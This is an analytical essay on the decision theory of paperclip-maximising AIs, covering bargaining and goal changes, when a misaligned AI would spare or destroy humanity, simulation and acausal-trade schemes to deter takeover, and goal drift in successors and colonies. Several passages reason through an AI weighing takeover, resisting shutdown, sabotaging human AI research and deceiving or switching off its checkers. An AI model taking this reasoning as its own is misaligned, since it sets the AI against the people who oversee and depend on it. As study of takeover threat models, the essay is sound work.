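A maximiser may find it easy to destroy what it has no hope of conquering. A staple maximiser that couldn't capture a galaxy full of paperclips might still be able to melt many of them, and could demand steel in return for not doing so. So a maximiser with a strong defence against invasion is still vulnerable to threats.

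### Changing goals to get better terms

Many of these failures would disappear if the agents could make promises that others believed. Bostrom suggests that one way to do this is to visibly adopt a final goal of keeping promises. He also notes that an agent may have reason to change its goals because others draw conclusions about it from them, or simply prefer it to have certain goals.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would usually have to hold for an agent to change its own goal. The agent must expect the change to produce a better result as judged by its present goal, it must care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to observe its goal at least partly.

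They illustrate this with a paperclip maximiser whose programmers can still switch it off. If it only promised to look after the programmers, they would expect it to break the promise once it was strong enough. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it will make more paperclips with that goal than if they switch it off. When it later becomes strong enough to turn them into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

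The ability to change goals can also undermine trust. An agent has less to lose by breaking a promise if it can repair its reputation afterwards by visibly adopting a more honest goal. And if everyone knows that an agent could bind itself to tell the truth, it looks suspicious if it doesn't bind itself.

An agent can also use a commitment to demand a larger share. In another example from Miller and colleagues, two agents have to agree how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that hated getting less than $80 could probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing. Similarly, if the paperclip maximiser visibly commits to fighting unless it gets 59 units, the staple maximiser should accept 41, since it expects only 40 from war. If both make this commitment at the same time, they go to war. One way to avoid this is a conditional commitment, such as demanding 59 units only from a rival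 that hasn't already committed to demanding more than 41.

An agent could similarly adopt a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, so that threatening it would be pointless. Miller and colleagues point out that the agent would have trouble defining blackmail. A rival that demands 80 per cent seems to be blackmailing the agent, but a café that won't hand over a coffee unless you pay isn't, and a rule that separates the two is hard to write.

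The strangest example is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It makes itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies will make them. This serves its original goal, because green paperclips are still paperclips. The trick would fail against an enemy that knew the maximiser's history.

Agents would face the most pressure to change their goals if many of them had the same technology, any that fell slightly behind would die, and they couldn't agree to limit the competition. Each could then gain an advantage by caring slightly more about being a good ally or a dangerous enemy. Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to give up nearly everything else they cared about, and perhaps to end up with almost the same goal as one another, though a former paperclip maximiser would probably still value paperclips a little.

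Miller and colleagues present all this as a violation only of a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which any level of intelligence can go with any goal in every environment. They accept that each combination could be possible in some environment. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so their argument doesn't refute it. The argument is a bigger problem for the idea that agents will protect their final goals, which is least reliable when other agents are powerful and can see those goals.

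### Building one successor

The two maximisers could go further and merge. They might both adopt the same mixed goal, or they might build a single successor and hand over everything they control. The simplest mixed goal is a weighted sum:

U = w × paperclips + (1 − w) × staples.

Merging is especially useful if some resources suit one product better than the other. Suppose one deposit could make 100 paperclips or 60 staples, another could make 60 paperclips or 100 staples, and war again destroys 20 per cent.

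| Arrangement | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| War with even odds | 64 | 64 |
| Each agent takes half of each deposit | 80 | 80 |
| A successor with equal weights | 100 | 100 |

The agents could also reach 100 of each by dividing the two deposits between them, but they would still have to guard their deposits. If defence used up 30 per cent of the steel, they would end up with 70 of each. A single successor would not need to defend itself against either of them.

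The weights must be chosen carefully. If a gram of steel could make one paperclip or 30 staples, a successor that weighted the two equally would make only staples. Raising the weight on paperclips above 30/31 would make it produce only paperclips, and no weight would reliably give a mixture.

A different formula solves this problem:

U = w × log(paperclips) + (1 − w) × log(staples).

This successor would devote a share w of the steel to paperclips, so any value of w between 0.4 and 0.6 would give both agents more than they expect from war. But it would be more cautious than its makers. It would refuse a bet with even odds of tripling the steel or losing all of it, though both makers would accept.

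Each agent also has to be confident that the other isn't cheating. Suppose a merger is worth 50 units to an agent if its partner is honest and nothing if its partner betrays it. Since war is worth 40, the agent should merge only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its partner is honest. It would need evidence that the successor has the agreed goal and that its partner hasn't kept a hidden fleet.

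Miller and colleagues suggest that agents could show each other their code, or let a program they both trust examine it and report only their goals. An agent could also rewrite itself to make its goal easier to read. If an agent is spread over light years, its code has to exist in many places, which makes the code harder to hide. But the distance also slows a merger, because a colony a million light years away won't receive the new goal for at least a million years.

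An agent that changes its goal might also have hidden something that will later restore the old one. After the change it would no longer want this to happen, so it would search its own code for anything its former self had planted. Both this search and its partners' suspicions make changing goals less worthwhile.

A merger can also turn out badly for one side even if nobody cheats. Suppose the two agents adopt equal weights and then meet a third, which loves staples, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They will agree if, under their mixed goal, the extra staples they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser then ends up working to get rid of paperclips, even though each change it accepted looked like an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues, who tell this story with thumbtacks, say that the paperclip maximiser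 should have protected itself by agreeing to the first change only on condition that any later one also be an improvement by its original standard.

### When one side is much weaker

A weaker agent has less chance of winning a war and therefore less reason to start one. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this to AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He argues that whether such a system attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. If these outcomes are worth C, S and F to it, it attacks only if its chance of success is greater than

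(C − F) / (S − F).

Suppose a paperclip maximiser would have 100 units if it won a fight and nothing if it lost. If peace gives it 10 units, it attacks when its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If its chance of winning were 90 per cent, humans would have to give it 90 units to keep the peace.

An agent that is easier to satisfy needs far less to prefer peace. If peace gives the 32-paperclip agent a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its paperclips, and defeat would mean losing them, it attacks only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of winning. Shulman suggests that if people can't make AI systems reliably safe, they could build systems that need few resources to be satisfied, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets from cooperating and what it would get from successful aggression. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*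 makes a similar proposal, and adds that an AI might then be more willing to reveal what it wants.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. An agent whose utility is the square root of its resources gets a utility of 1 from one unit and 10 from 100 units, so a guaranteed unit deters it from fighting for 100 unless its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. For a maximiser that values every unit equally, the threshold would be 1 per cent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that payments of about 10 cents a day might be enough to deter sufficiently risk-averse systems. Payments this small would do little to help an AI take over, and it would have reason to believe that people would keep making them.

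These proposals work best while the AI might well lose a war. If the stronger side has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1 per cent of the total, it will let the weaker side keep at most about 1.1 per cent. Both sides would still prefer some bargain to war, but if negotiating it and checking the weaker side's compliance used up more than 0.1 per cent of the total, the stronger side would rather fight. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, and compares the extreme case of unequal power to people stepping on anthills.

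A weak agent can improve its terms by making itself harder to conquer. If it could make war destroy 5 per cent of the total instead of 0.1 per cent, the stronger side would do better by letting it keep up to almost 6 per cent than by fighting. Having skills or knowledge that the stronger side couldn't get by force might also help, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares found that an agent trades as long as trade yields more than conquest.

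But the weaker side also has to worry about whether the agreement will last. If it gives up its weapons in return for a promise of 6 per cent, the stronger side no longer has to fear the destruction that made the promise worthwhile. The weaker side then depends on the stronger one having verifiably changed its goals or having some other reason for restraint.

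## Whether possible stronger agents give a reason to spare weaker ones

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise. But the superintelligence may itself be weaker than another agent. A paperclip maximiser that might one day meet a stronger agent, or might already be watched by one, may end up with more paperclips if it treats humanity as that agent would want.

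For a maximiser to spare humanity for this reason, five things have to be true:

1. Stronger agents are likely enough to exist and to affect it.
2. Some of them care how it treats the weak, and would use their own resources to reward or punish it.
3. They can find out what it did.
4. Sparing humanity takes few resources.
5. Nothing that takes fewer resources would earn the same reward.

The existence of stronger agents is probably the easiest of these to accept. Even the most pessimistic estimate by Sandberg and colleagues gives a 15 per cent chance of other civilisations in the observable universe, and the maximiser might also be in a simulation.

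It is less clear that a stronger agent would learn how the maximiser had treated humans. If the two meet a billion years from now, the maximiser will have had plenty of time to destroy the evidence or forge a record of kindness. Living humans would be better evidence of kindness than a record, but the maximiser could make some from stored genomes shortly before the meeting.

### How large the reward must be

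Suppose a maximiser controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and sparing humanity means leaving it the Sun. The maximiser gives up one part in 10^11 of its paperclips. Let q be the chance that sparing humanity would earn it a reward, and r the chance that it would lose a reward of the same size. Let G be the size of the reward and D the loss from any delay, both as shares of what the maximiser would otherwise have. It spares humanity if

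(q − r) × G > 10^−11 + D.

If the reward were 1 per cent of a galaxy and there were no delay, a net chance of more than one in a billion would be enough.

However many stars a maximiser has, it values the last as much as the first, so it would give one up only if it expected at least a star's worth of paperclips in return. The Sun's small share of the resources matters because an agent with vast resources could easily give the maximiser more than it would get from using the Sun.

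If the maximiser can reach other galaxies, the delay usually matters much more than the star. The Sun is less than one part in 10^20 of the stars within the maximiser's reach. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range. If other civilisations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. Even at Ord's lower rate, a month's delay loses over a billion times as much as giving up the Sun.

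The delay from sparing humanity depends on where the maximiser builds its first factories. The fastest option might be to cover the Earth with them, which would make the planet uninhabitable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month. Matolcsi suggests that the maximiser could build on Mars instead. It could also collect nearly all of the Sun's energy without letting people freeze, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of that energy.

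The table shows the net chance of a reward, q − r, that would make sparing humanity worthwhile. Matolcsi thinks people could easily be persuaded to set aside about a ten-millionth of their resources for such rewards.

| What the maximiser loses | If the reward is 1% of what it can reach | If the reward is a ten-millionth |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun, if it has only one galaxy | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
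| A month of expansion | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| A year of expansion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 |
| A year of expansion, with others approaching | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |

A minuscule chance of reward is not always enough to give a maximiser a reason to spare weaker agents. If the reward would be small and come after a long delay, the maximiser has to think it quite likely that somebody will provide it.

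### Agents that would reward the opposite

The formula subtracts r because some stronger agents might prefer the maximiser to destroy humanity. For example, a simulator might be testing which AI makes the most paperclips, or an alien maximiser might favour trading partners that waste nothing. If the chance of a reward for sparing humanity is three in a million and the chance of an equal reward for destroying it is two in a million, only the difference, one in a million, counts in favour of sparing it. If the chances are equal, the maximiser does whatever it would have done anyway. Agents that would be generous to the maximiser in either case give it no reason to change its behaviour.

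This is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, discussed in an earlier section. Nate Soares, who helped build the model of a universe divided into regions, sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans.

Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, argues that an AI that spares humanity can still destroy it later, whereas destroying it is irreversible. This gives a maximiser a good reason to wait if it expects to learn more about who might be watching, but a weaker one if waiting is dangerous. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

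There is a better reason to think that q is larger than r. Many evolved species may at some point fear that something they built will wipe them out, and those that survive have a motive to reward mercy. It is harder to see why anyone would reward the killing of a powerless species. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) describes this as possible, perhaps as part of a threat, but unlikely.

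Even if stronger agents reward mercy, the maximiser has to guess whom they want it to spare. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes that powerful civilisations should simulate agents that believe they rule their universe, and reward those that are kind to the weak. In the comments, Matolcsi asked how an AI would know that its simulators cared about humans rather than octopuses or even rocks. The post's author replied that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, because there are about 10^22 stars to share. Matolcsi answered that there might not be enough room if almost anything counted as an agent, or if agents that didn't exist yet were included.

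If a maximiser on Earth is in a simulation of a planet about to build advanced AI, the simulators probably have some interest in such planets. They may be descendants of the people who lived on one, or of the AI built there.

### A maximiser that might be in a simulation

A simulator can easily find out what the maximiser does, because it runs the maximiser's world. In Bostrom's 2012 footnote, the agent acts on its guess about what kind of simulation it is in. Rolf Nelson had already tried to influence that guess. According to Turchin, Nelson promised in 2007 that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real hostile AI would then have to consider whether it was one of the simulated ones.

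Matolcsi's version relies mainly on rewarding the AI for sparing humans. Humans who have built a friendly superintelligence and settled much of the universe simulate many worlds in which a new AI takes over. If the AI leaves the simulated humans alive and free on Earth, and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

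Suppose an AI that wants only real paperclips assigns probability s to being in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is in one and loses it one planet if it isn't. Ignoring delay, it should spare the Earth if 10s is greater than 1 − s, which means s is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Matolcsi would offer more planets to an AI that lost more by waiting.

The AI must change its code before it becomes intelligent enough to tell whether its world is real. Otherwise, it could investigate first and spare the humans only if it found that they were simulated. Under the rules, an attempt to investigate therefore counts as a refusal. As a real AI spread through space, it would become more confident that nobody was simulating so much matter, but the change to its code would already bind it.

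An agent with a modest goal has even more reason to accept. An agent that wants 32 paperclips loses almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, but it could lose everything it wants if it is switched off. Matolcsi would ask such an agent to hand power to a successor that serves humanity. The simulators would guarantee that the agent achieved its goal if it did so, give it a 50 per cent chance if it only spared the humans, and give it at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them.

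The newer scheme offers the AI a reward, which avoids a weakness in Nelson's plan to threaten it with being switched off. An agent known to give in to threats invites more of them, so a capable AI might ignore the threat. Matolcsi accepts this possibility, and argues that a simulated AI in the newer scheme is better off for having existed, even if it refuses the offer.

A hostile AI could also run simulations. One commenter on Matolcsi's post imagines an AI that takes over, simulates many copies of its younger self, and lets them pursue their goals. The young AI would then have less reason to think its world was a simulation run by humans. Matolcsi replies that humans would have the advantage because some of them would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that valued every planet equally would not.

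For an agent that adds up paperclips across every world it might be in, the number of simulations doesn't matter, because getting ten planets in each of a million simulations is worth the same to it as getting ten million planets in one. Matolcsi agrees but would still run many simulations in case the AI reasons less consistently. For a true maximiser, the scheme is a trade between humans who succeeded in controlling AI and AIs that escaped control.

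### Cheaper ways to earn the same reward

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* warns against this style of argument. Kind policies, such as employing humans or learning from their experience, can yield some paperclips, but there is usually an unkind policy that yields more. The maximiser could replace the workers with better machines, or take human brains apart, store what they know and simulate many more lives than people could live. Since it has no preference for kindness, it will keep searching until it finds the policy that yields more paperclips.

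A maximiser might be able to earn a reward for sparing humanity without leaving people alive. Soares accepts that it might store copies of human brains in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. Turchin suggests that if an AI must kill people, it should do so reversibly. Stored brains would take up very little matter, and the maximiser could use the Earth for paperclips immediately.

Stronger agents could prevent this by offering more for living humans. In Matolcsi's example, they offer ten planets if the AI leaves people physically alive, but only two if it kills them and runs copies of their minds in a virtual world. If running the copies takes almost no resources, doing so is worth 2s planets to the AI, while sparing the Earth is worth 10s − (1 − s). Sparing the Earth is better only if s is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If s were 5 per cent, running the copies would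 be worth a tenth of a planet to the AI, while sparing the Earth would leave it almost half a planet worse off.

Even a fairly small chance of a reward would give a maximiser reason to keep a record of the people it killed. It would need a larger chance, or a much larger reward, to have reason to spare them instead.

### Trade with agents the maximiser never meets

Humans might agree to such a trade because most of them value resources differently from a maximiser. Bostrom (2024) writes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100. A maximiser is indifferent between the two, so it could act as an insurer. Humans who succeed would give it resources in their worlds, and in return it would spare those who fail.

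Neither side can send the other a message, so each has to predict what the other would do, perhaps by simulating it, and do its own part only if it predicts that the other will too. Let p be the chance that humans succeed. The maximiser gives up one planet in the worlds where they fail, so it gains on average only if they give it more than (1 − p)/p planets in the worlds where they succeed. This threshold is 9 planets if p is 10 per cent, 99 if p is 1 per cent, and about a million if p is one in a million.

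In his comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that p, the share of worlds in which humanity succeeds, could be far lower than our uncertainty suggests. We might say that humanity has a 20 per cent chance because we don't know how hard it is to control AI. But if it is too hard for us, humans like us may fail almost everywhere, leaving hardly anyone with resources to offer in exchange for the others' survival. Soares thinks of the successful worlds as branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens. If success had required 75 quantum coin tosses to go the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would contain survivors, and they would have to give up everything they owned to save a single star for the others.

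Matolcsi replied that small accidents, such as an illness or a change of government policy, could easily make more difference than that over several years. Civilisations that diverged from ours long ago might also have done better. Soares answered that those civilisations would have many more failed worlds to rescue, and less reason to choose ours. Other AIs might also outbid them, since the Earth would go to whoever offered the most. For example, a staple maximiser in another branch could offer a planet's worth of paperclips in exchange for staples.

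The survivors might also decide not to keep their promise. People who fear for their children today might promise ten planets to save one, but a million years later their descendants might have better uses for all ten. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Another argued that an AI with no information about what the survivors would decide would put the chance of them keeping their promise at about half, and would still accept the deal.

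Soares later gave up his argument that distant survivors would waste most of their payments on imaginary hostile AIs because they couldn't tell which ones really existed. Matolcsi persuaded him that aliens could avoid this problem by waiting until a real civilisation near them was about to build a hostile AI. Soares still thinks that the aliens could simply reveal themselves and buy the humans. He expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant, because the buyers would decide what happened to the people they bought.

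An agent might also help distant strangers without expecting them to predict its choice. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers an agent that follows evidential decision theory, and so chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. If it believes that similar agents exist elsewhere, its choice is evidence about theirs, so helping them gives it evidence that they are helping it.

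A paperclip maximiser could use this reasoning to justify making some staples, in the hope that distant staple maximisers were making paperclips. But humans it had already defeated would have no paperclips to offer, so it wouldn't spare them on these grounds unless enough of the distant agents wanted it to.

### The cosmic host

In an unfinished 2024 essay, Bostrom describes a "cosmic host" of one or more powerful agents whose preferences and agreements dominate reality at the largest scale. It could include simulators, distant civilisations, gods or superintelligences that humans have yet to build. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because any of several independent possibilities would be enough. For example, if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

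The host might care about places it can't reach, either for their own sake or because what happens there affects how its members treat each other. It could influence these places by doing something in its own territory that an agent there wants. For example, it might make paperclips in one of its galaxies only if it predicted that a maximiser beyond its reach would follow certain rules.

Bostrom argues that humans would have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect the host's norms. Only the self-interested reasons would matter to a maximiser that cares only about paperclips. He also notes that some of these reasons might depend on uncertainty. An agent might follow the norms while unsure whether it was in a simulation, then stop once confident that it wasn't.

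It is also unclear whether the norms would protect the weak. The host might care about the welfare of people in distant regions, but Bostrom leaves open whose preferences would count most. He mentions, among other possibilities, one vote for each civilisation or one for each joule of usable energy. Humanity would have a real say under the first rule but almost none under the second. If the host consisted mostly of AIs that had escaped their makers' control and shared the same goal, it might welcome another AI with that goal, however many resources the new AI wanted to acquire.

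Otherwise, Bostrom expects the host to care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its particular goal, and perhaps to prefer one that is easily satisfied. Cooperating could require much more of a paperclip maximiser than sparing one planet. The host's norms might allow it to use only part of the resources it controlled for paperclips, and it would obey them only if it expected to get more paperclips that way.

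*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether the idea is testable and points out that Bostrom's argument relies on assumptions about what advanced AI systems would want, whether aliens would expand, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. For a maximiser, uncertainty about these assumptions is uncertainty about the size of q − r. The essay makes it more plausible that somebody powerful is interested in what the maximiser does, but gives much less reason to think they want it to leave humans alone.

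### How far a small reason goes

In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He therefore expects even a tiny preference about humanity, or a weak argument for cooperation, to outweigh the gain. He says humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many minor concerns, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

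Many real AI systems might have several concerns, and a small one could be enough to save the Earth if the others were nearly satisfied. A true maximiser has only one concern, so somebody would have to offer it something that served that concern in exchange for sparing the Earth.

Redwood Research's notes cover AIs in general, not just maximisers. They put the chance that an AI which took over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85 per cent, whether because it cared about them or because others might reward it. But they put the chance that such a takeover would kill everyone at 25 per cent, and the average share of people killed at about half. A commenter put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, including 5 to 10 per cent for dealings with aliens and 1 per cent for trade with humans in other branches.

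A small motive to spare humanity can fail if the AI is impatient or overlooks so minor a concern. It can also fail if several AIs are competing, because although a month's delay loses only a tiny share of the reachable universe, an AI that fell a month behind a rival could lose almost everything. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The possibility of a stronger agent might therefore give a maximiser a reason to spare humanity, but a rival of equal strength could make doing so too risky.

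A maximiser that spared humanity might later stop. If it became sure that nobody was watching, it would lose its reason for restraint, unless it had already changed its own code, as Matolcsi's simulators would require.

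## Copies, successors and colonies as new rivals

A maximiser that had defeated or avoided every other agent could still create new rivals. To gather resources across space, it has to rely on improved versions of itself, copies, and colonies too far away to supervise. If one of these ends up with a different final goal, it becomes a rival that already controls some of the maximiser's resources.

### When a goal survives self-modification

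A paperclip maximiser that could rewrite itself as a staple maximiser would normally refuse, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. If it judged them by the goal it would have afterwards, it could do best by adopting a goal that was already satisfied. If it didn't anticipate the consequences, it might change its goal by accident while trying to make its code run faster.

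This result assumes an agent that optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops the assumption and concludes that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment with its original goal deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. Incomplete knowledge doesn't have this effect. The deterioration probably occurs because the agent produced by a poor modification then chooses the next one.

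*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a successor more intelligent than its maker will have to act in situations the maker can't understand, and that the maker may not fully understand its own goal. If the successor discovers an exotic form of matter, for example, it has to decide whether a bent piece of that matter counts as a paperclip.

### A paperclip AI that declines to gather power

Gans models the problem with a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything that a weaker agent has. Taking uses up no resources, and agents can't form coalitions. An AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources therefore ends up with all the resources.

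A newly built paperclip AI, however, starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gathering power. It could also switch on a research specialist, which might find a way to make paperclips out of wood.

In the model, an agent that switches on an AI faces a control problem if three conditions hold:

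- The new AI has different interests from the agent.
- It wants more resources than it could find among agents no stronger than the one that switched it on.
- It is stronger than that agent.

The power specialist meets all three conditions, whether a human or the paperclip AI switches it on. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and everyone else's, and use them to gather more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the power specialist off. The paperclip AI does switch on the research specialist, which has no power and has the same reason not to switch on a power specialist. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get resources only through voluntary trade, and that its existence would leave people no worse off.

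The paperclip AI might try to give the power specialist the goal of handing over whatever it took. Gans replies that the specialist would have to switch itself off when it had finished. If it saw any chance that it might still be needed, it would keep running and gathering power, just as the agent that wants 32 paperclips keeps testing them.

Gans accepts that the argument fails if an AI can become more powerful itself while committing its later self to its original goal, and says that whether this is possible can't be determined from the model. The argument also depends on the paperclip AI having something to lose. An agent with no power keeps its resources only as long as stronger agents leave them alone. If a nail-maker were about to take its resources, the paperclip AI would lose nothing by switching on the power specialist, and would do so for even a tiny chance of more paperclips.

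### Why an AI might not build its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions about specialists. He argues that the usual reasons people have to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI deciding whether to build one.

The AI could copy its objective function, the formula that rewarded it during training, into its successor. But the successor would still be a more capable competitor if the formula rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself. Exact copies would also compete with each other if each copy's goal referred to itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because an AI learns little from rewards for paperclips it didn't make.

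Even if both AIs share a formula that counts every paperclip, they may not aim to raise that count. In Salib's example, the first AI learns in training to value bending metal into paperclips. Its successor discovers that casting them is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI cares only about bending and would regard the cast ones as a waste of metal.

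Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were always scarce during training. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys themselves as well as opening chests.

An AI that changed its own code would face the same danger. In reply to comments on his argument, Salib added that if the change altered the AI's goal, the new version wouldn't want to change back.

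The risk that a successor will have different goals can stop an AI from improving itself only if the AI recognises that risk before it can remove it. Salib considers the six possible orders in which AI systems could gain three abilities: recognising the risk, improving themselves, and aligning the improved versions. He expects them in that order. An AI that can do advanced machine learning research probably understands that a successor could have different goals. Alignment would come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. The AI would therefore stop at roughly human ability until it had solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon too.

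AI systems would also have to restrain each other. Salib thinks they might manage this better than people do, because there may be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. They might even sabotage human research on more capable systems.

He predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. But according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI systems are doing more of the work of making models smarter, including writing the code and running the evaluations. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because these systems work for companies that want better models, and an independent AI might act differently.

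### Why it might build one anyway

A maximiser can have reason to build a successor even if the successor probably won't share its goal. Suppose the maximiser can make one unit of paperclips on its own. A successor with the same goal would make 1,000 units, and one with a different goal would leave it with none. Building the successor raises the expected number of paperclips if the chance that it shares the goal is above 0.1 per cent. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips, and already had them, would have no reason to take the risk.

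The danger alone is therefore unlikely to stop a maximiser, but the maximiser may have good reason to wait for a safer successor. Suppose a century of research would raise the chance that the successor shares its goal from 50 to 99 per cent. If the maximiser has no rivals, waiting would nearly double its expected output and put only about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of range.

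Rivals can reverse this choice. If there is a 60 per cent chance that another AI will take over during the century, a maximiser that waits has only about a 40 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.99) of ending up with a successor that shares its goal. It does better to build one now if that would protect it from the other AI. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes the same point about AI companies, arguing that an AI that refuses to build its successor may expect another company's AI to go ahead anyway. The commenter adds that training may favour AIs that believe their alignment methods are good enough.

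Another comment describes a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs declined to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. If people played the AIs, as they usually do in such exercises, this suggests that people find the argument persuasive, but it is weak evidence of what real systems would do.

An AI might also proceed in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that it could first build a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust. In the discussion of whether AIs should refuse, one commenter thinks that an AI with a lead of a few months would have time to improve itself carefully, although this would be slower than doing so recklessly.

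Small steps are easier to check, but there are more of them. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, a sequence of 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of preserving it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that guarantees about one version of a system have to be checked again when a revised version chooses the next. The paper treats it as an open question whether safeguards persist over long sequences of updates.

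### Drift among colonies

The same calculation applies to self-copying probes. Suppose each new generation has a 1 per cent chance of goal drift, meaning that its final goal differs from its parent's. The share of lineages that still have the original goal after 100 generations is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

The other 63 per cent may have many different goals, so they may be rivals to each other as well as to the original maximiser. Early errors do the most damage because every later colony in the same branch inherits them.

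Some changes also help a colony multiply. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun imagines machines that put slightly more energy into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips, or that save material by making smaller paperclips. Without a central authority, these machines would eventually outnumber the rest, and making paperclips might survive only as a useless habit.

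A small advantage can have a large effect. Suppose each colony with the original goal founds two new colonies. Each new colony has a 1 per cent chance of its goal changing to copying itself. A colony with the changed goal founds 2.2 colonies on average. The table shows how many colonies in the newest generation still have the original goal.

| Generations | If changed colonies multiply no faster | If they found 10% more colonies |
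|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 30 | 74% | 33% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.03% |

Most changes of goal probably wouldn't help a colony to multiply, but a rare one that did could become common. If one colony in a million started with this 10 per cent advantage and no others changed, its descendants would be in the majority after about 145 generations, provided there was still room to expand.

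Colonies that share the original goal could grow as fast as those that only want to copy themselves by delaying paperclip production. Selection would then barely favour either kind. But the maximiser couldn't easily tell them apart, because both would behave the same way until it was time to make paperclips. It might not discover that some colonies had abandoned its goal until they controlled much of its territory.

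### Correcting errors

Drift caused by damaged data is the easiest kind to prevent. *AGI and lock in* describes how a digital system can store several copies of its goal and use the version that most of them agree on. If each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in each generation, the chance that three or more are damaged is about one in 100,000. After 100 generations, 99.9 per cent of lineages would still have the goal, compared with 37 per cent if each system stored only one copy.

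Protecting a computation takes more hardware than protecting stored data. With simple methods, the extra hardware is proportional to the logarithm of the number of operations, so a trillion operations need only about twice as much redundancy as a million.

These methods work only if errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy on one computer, so the copies have to be in different places. Redundancy also can't help if the maximiser described its goal wrongly, because every copy would contain the same mistake.

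An agent may stop pursuing a goal after it learns new things, even if its description of the goal is intact. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests reloading a stored original AI to check whether later systems have kept to their goals. A maximiser could send such an original with every probe. But the original might not understand a much more capable colony, and a colony whose goal had already changed would have reason to deceive it or switch it off.

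The maximiser could instead send out simple machines that can't learn or redesign themselves. They would be less likely to drift, but less able to deal with unfamiliar conditions or defend themselves against a rival.

### Central control and slower expansion

Distance makes it hard for the maximiser to correct its colonies. Suppose a colony 1,000 light years away changes its goal, and the number of colonies with the new goal doubles every century. News of the change takes 1,000 years to reach the maximiser, and any response takes at least another 1,000 years to arrive. By then there could be about a million such colonies, and an order to change back would have no effect because they would no longer share the maximiser's goal.

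A fast probe is hard to correct even soon after launch. If it travels at 99 per cent of light speed, a message sent a year after launch takes 99 years to catch up. At 80 per cent of light speed, the message takes four years.

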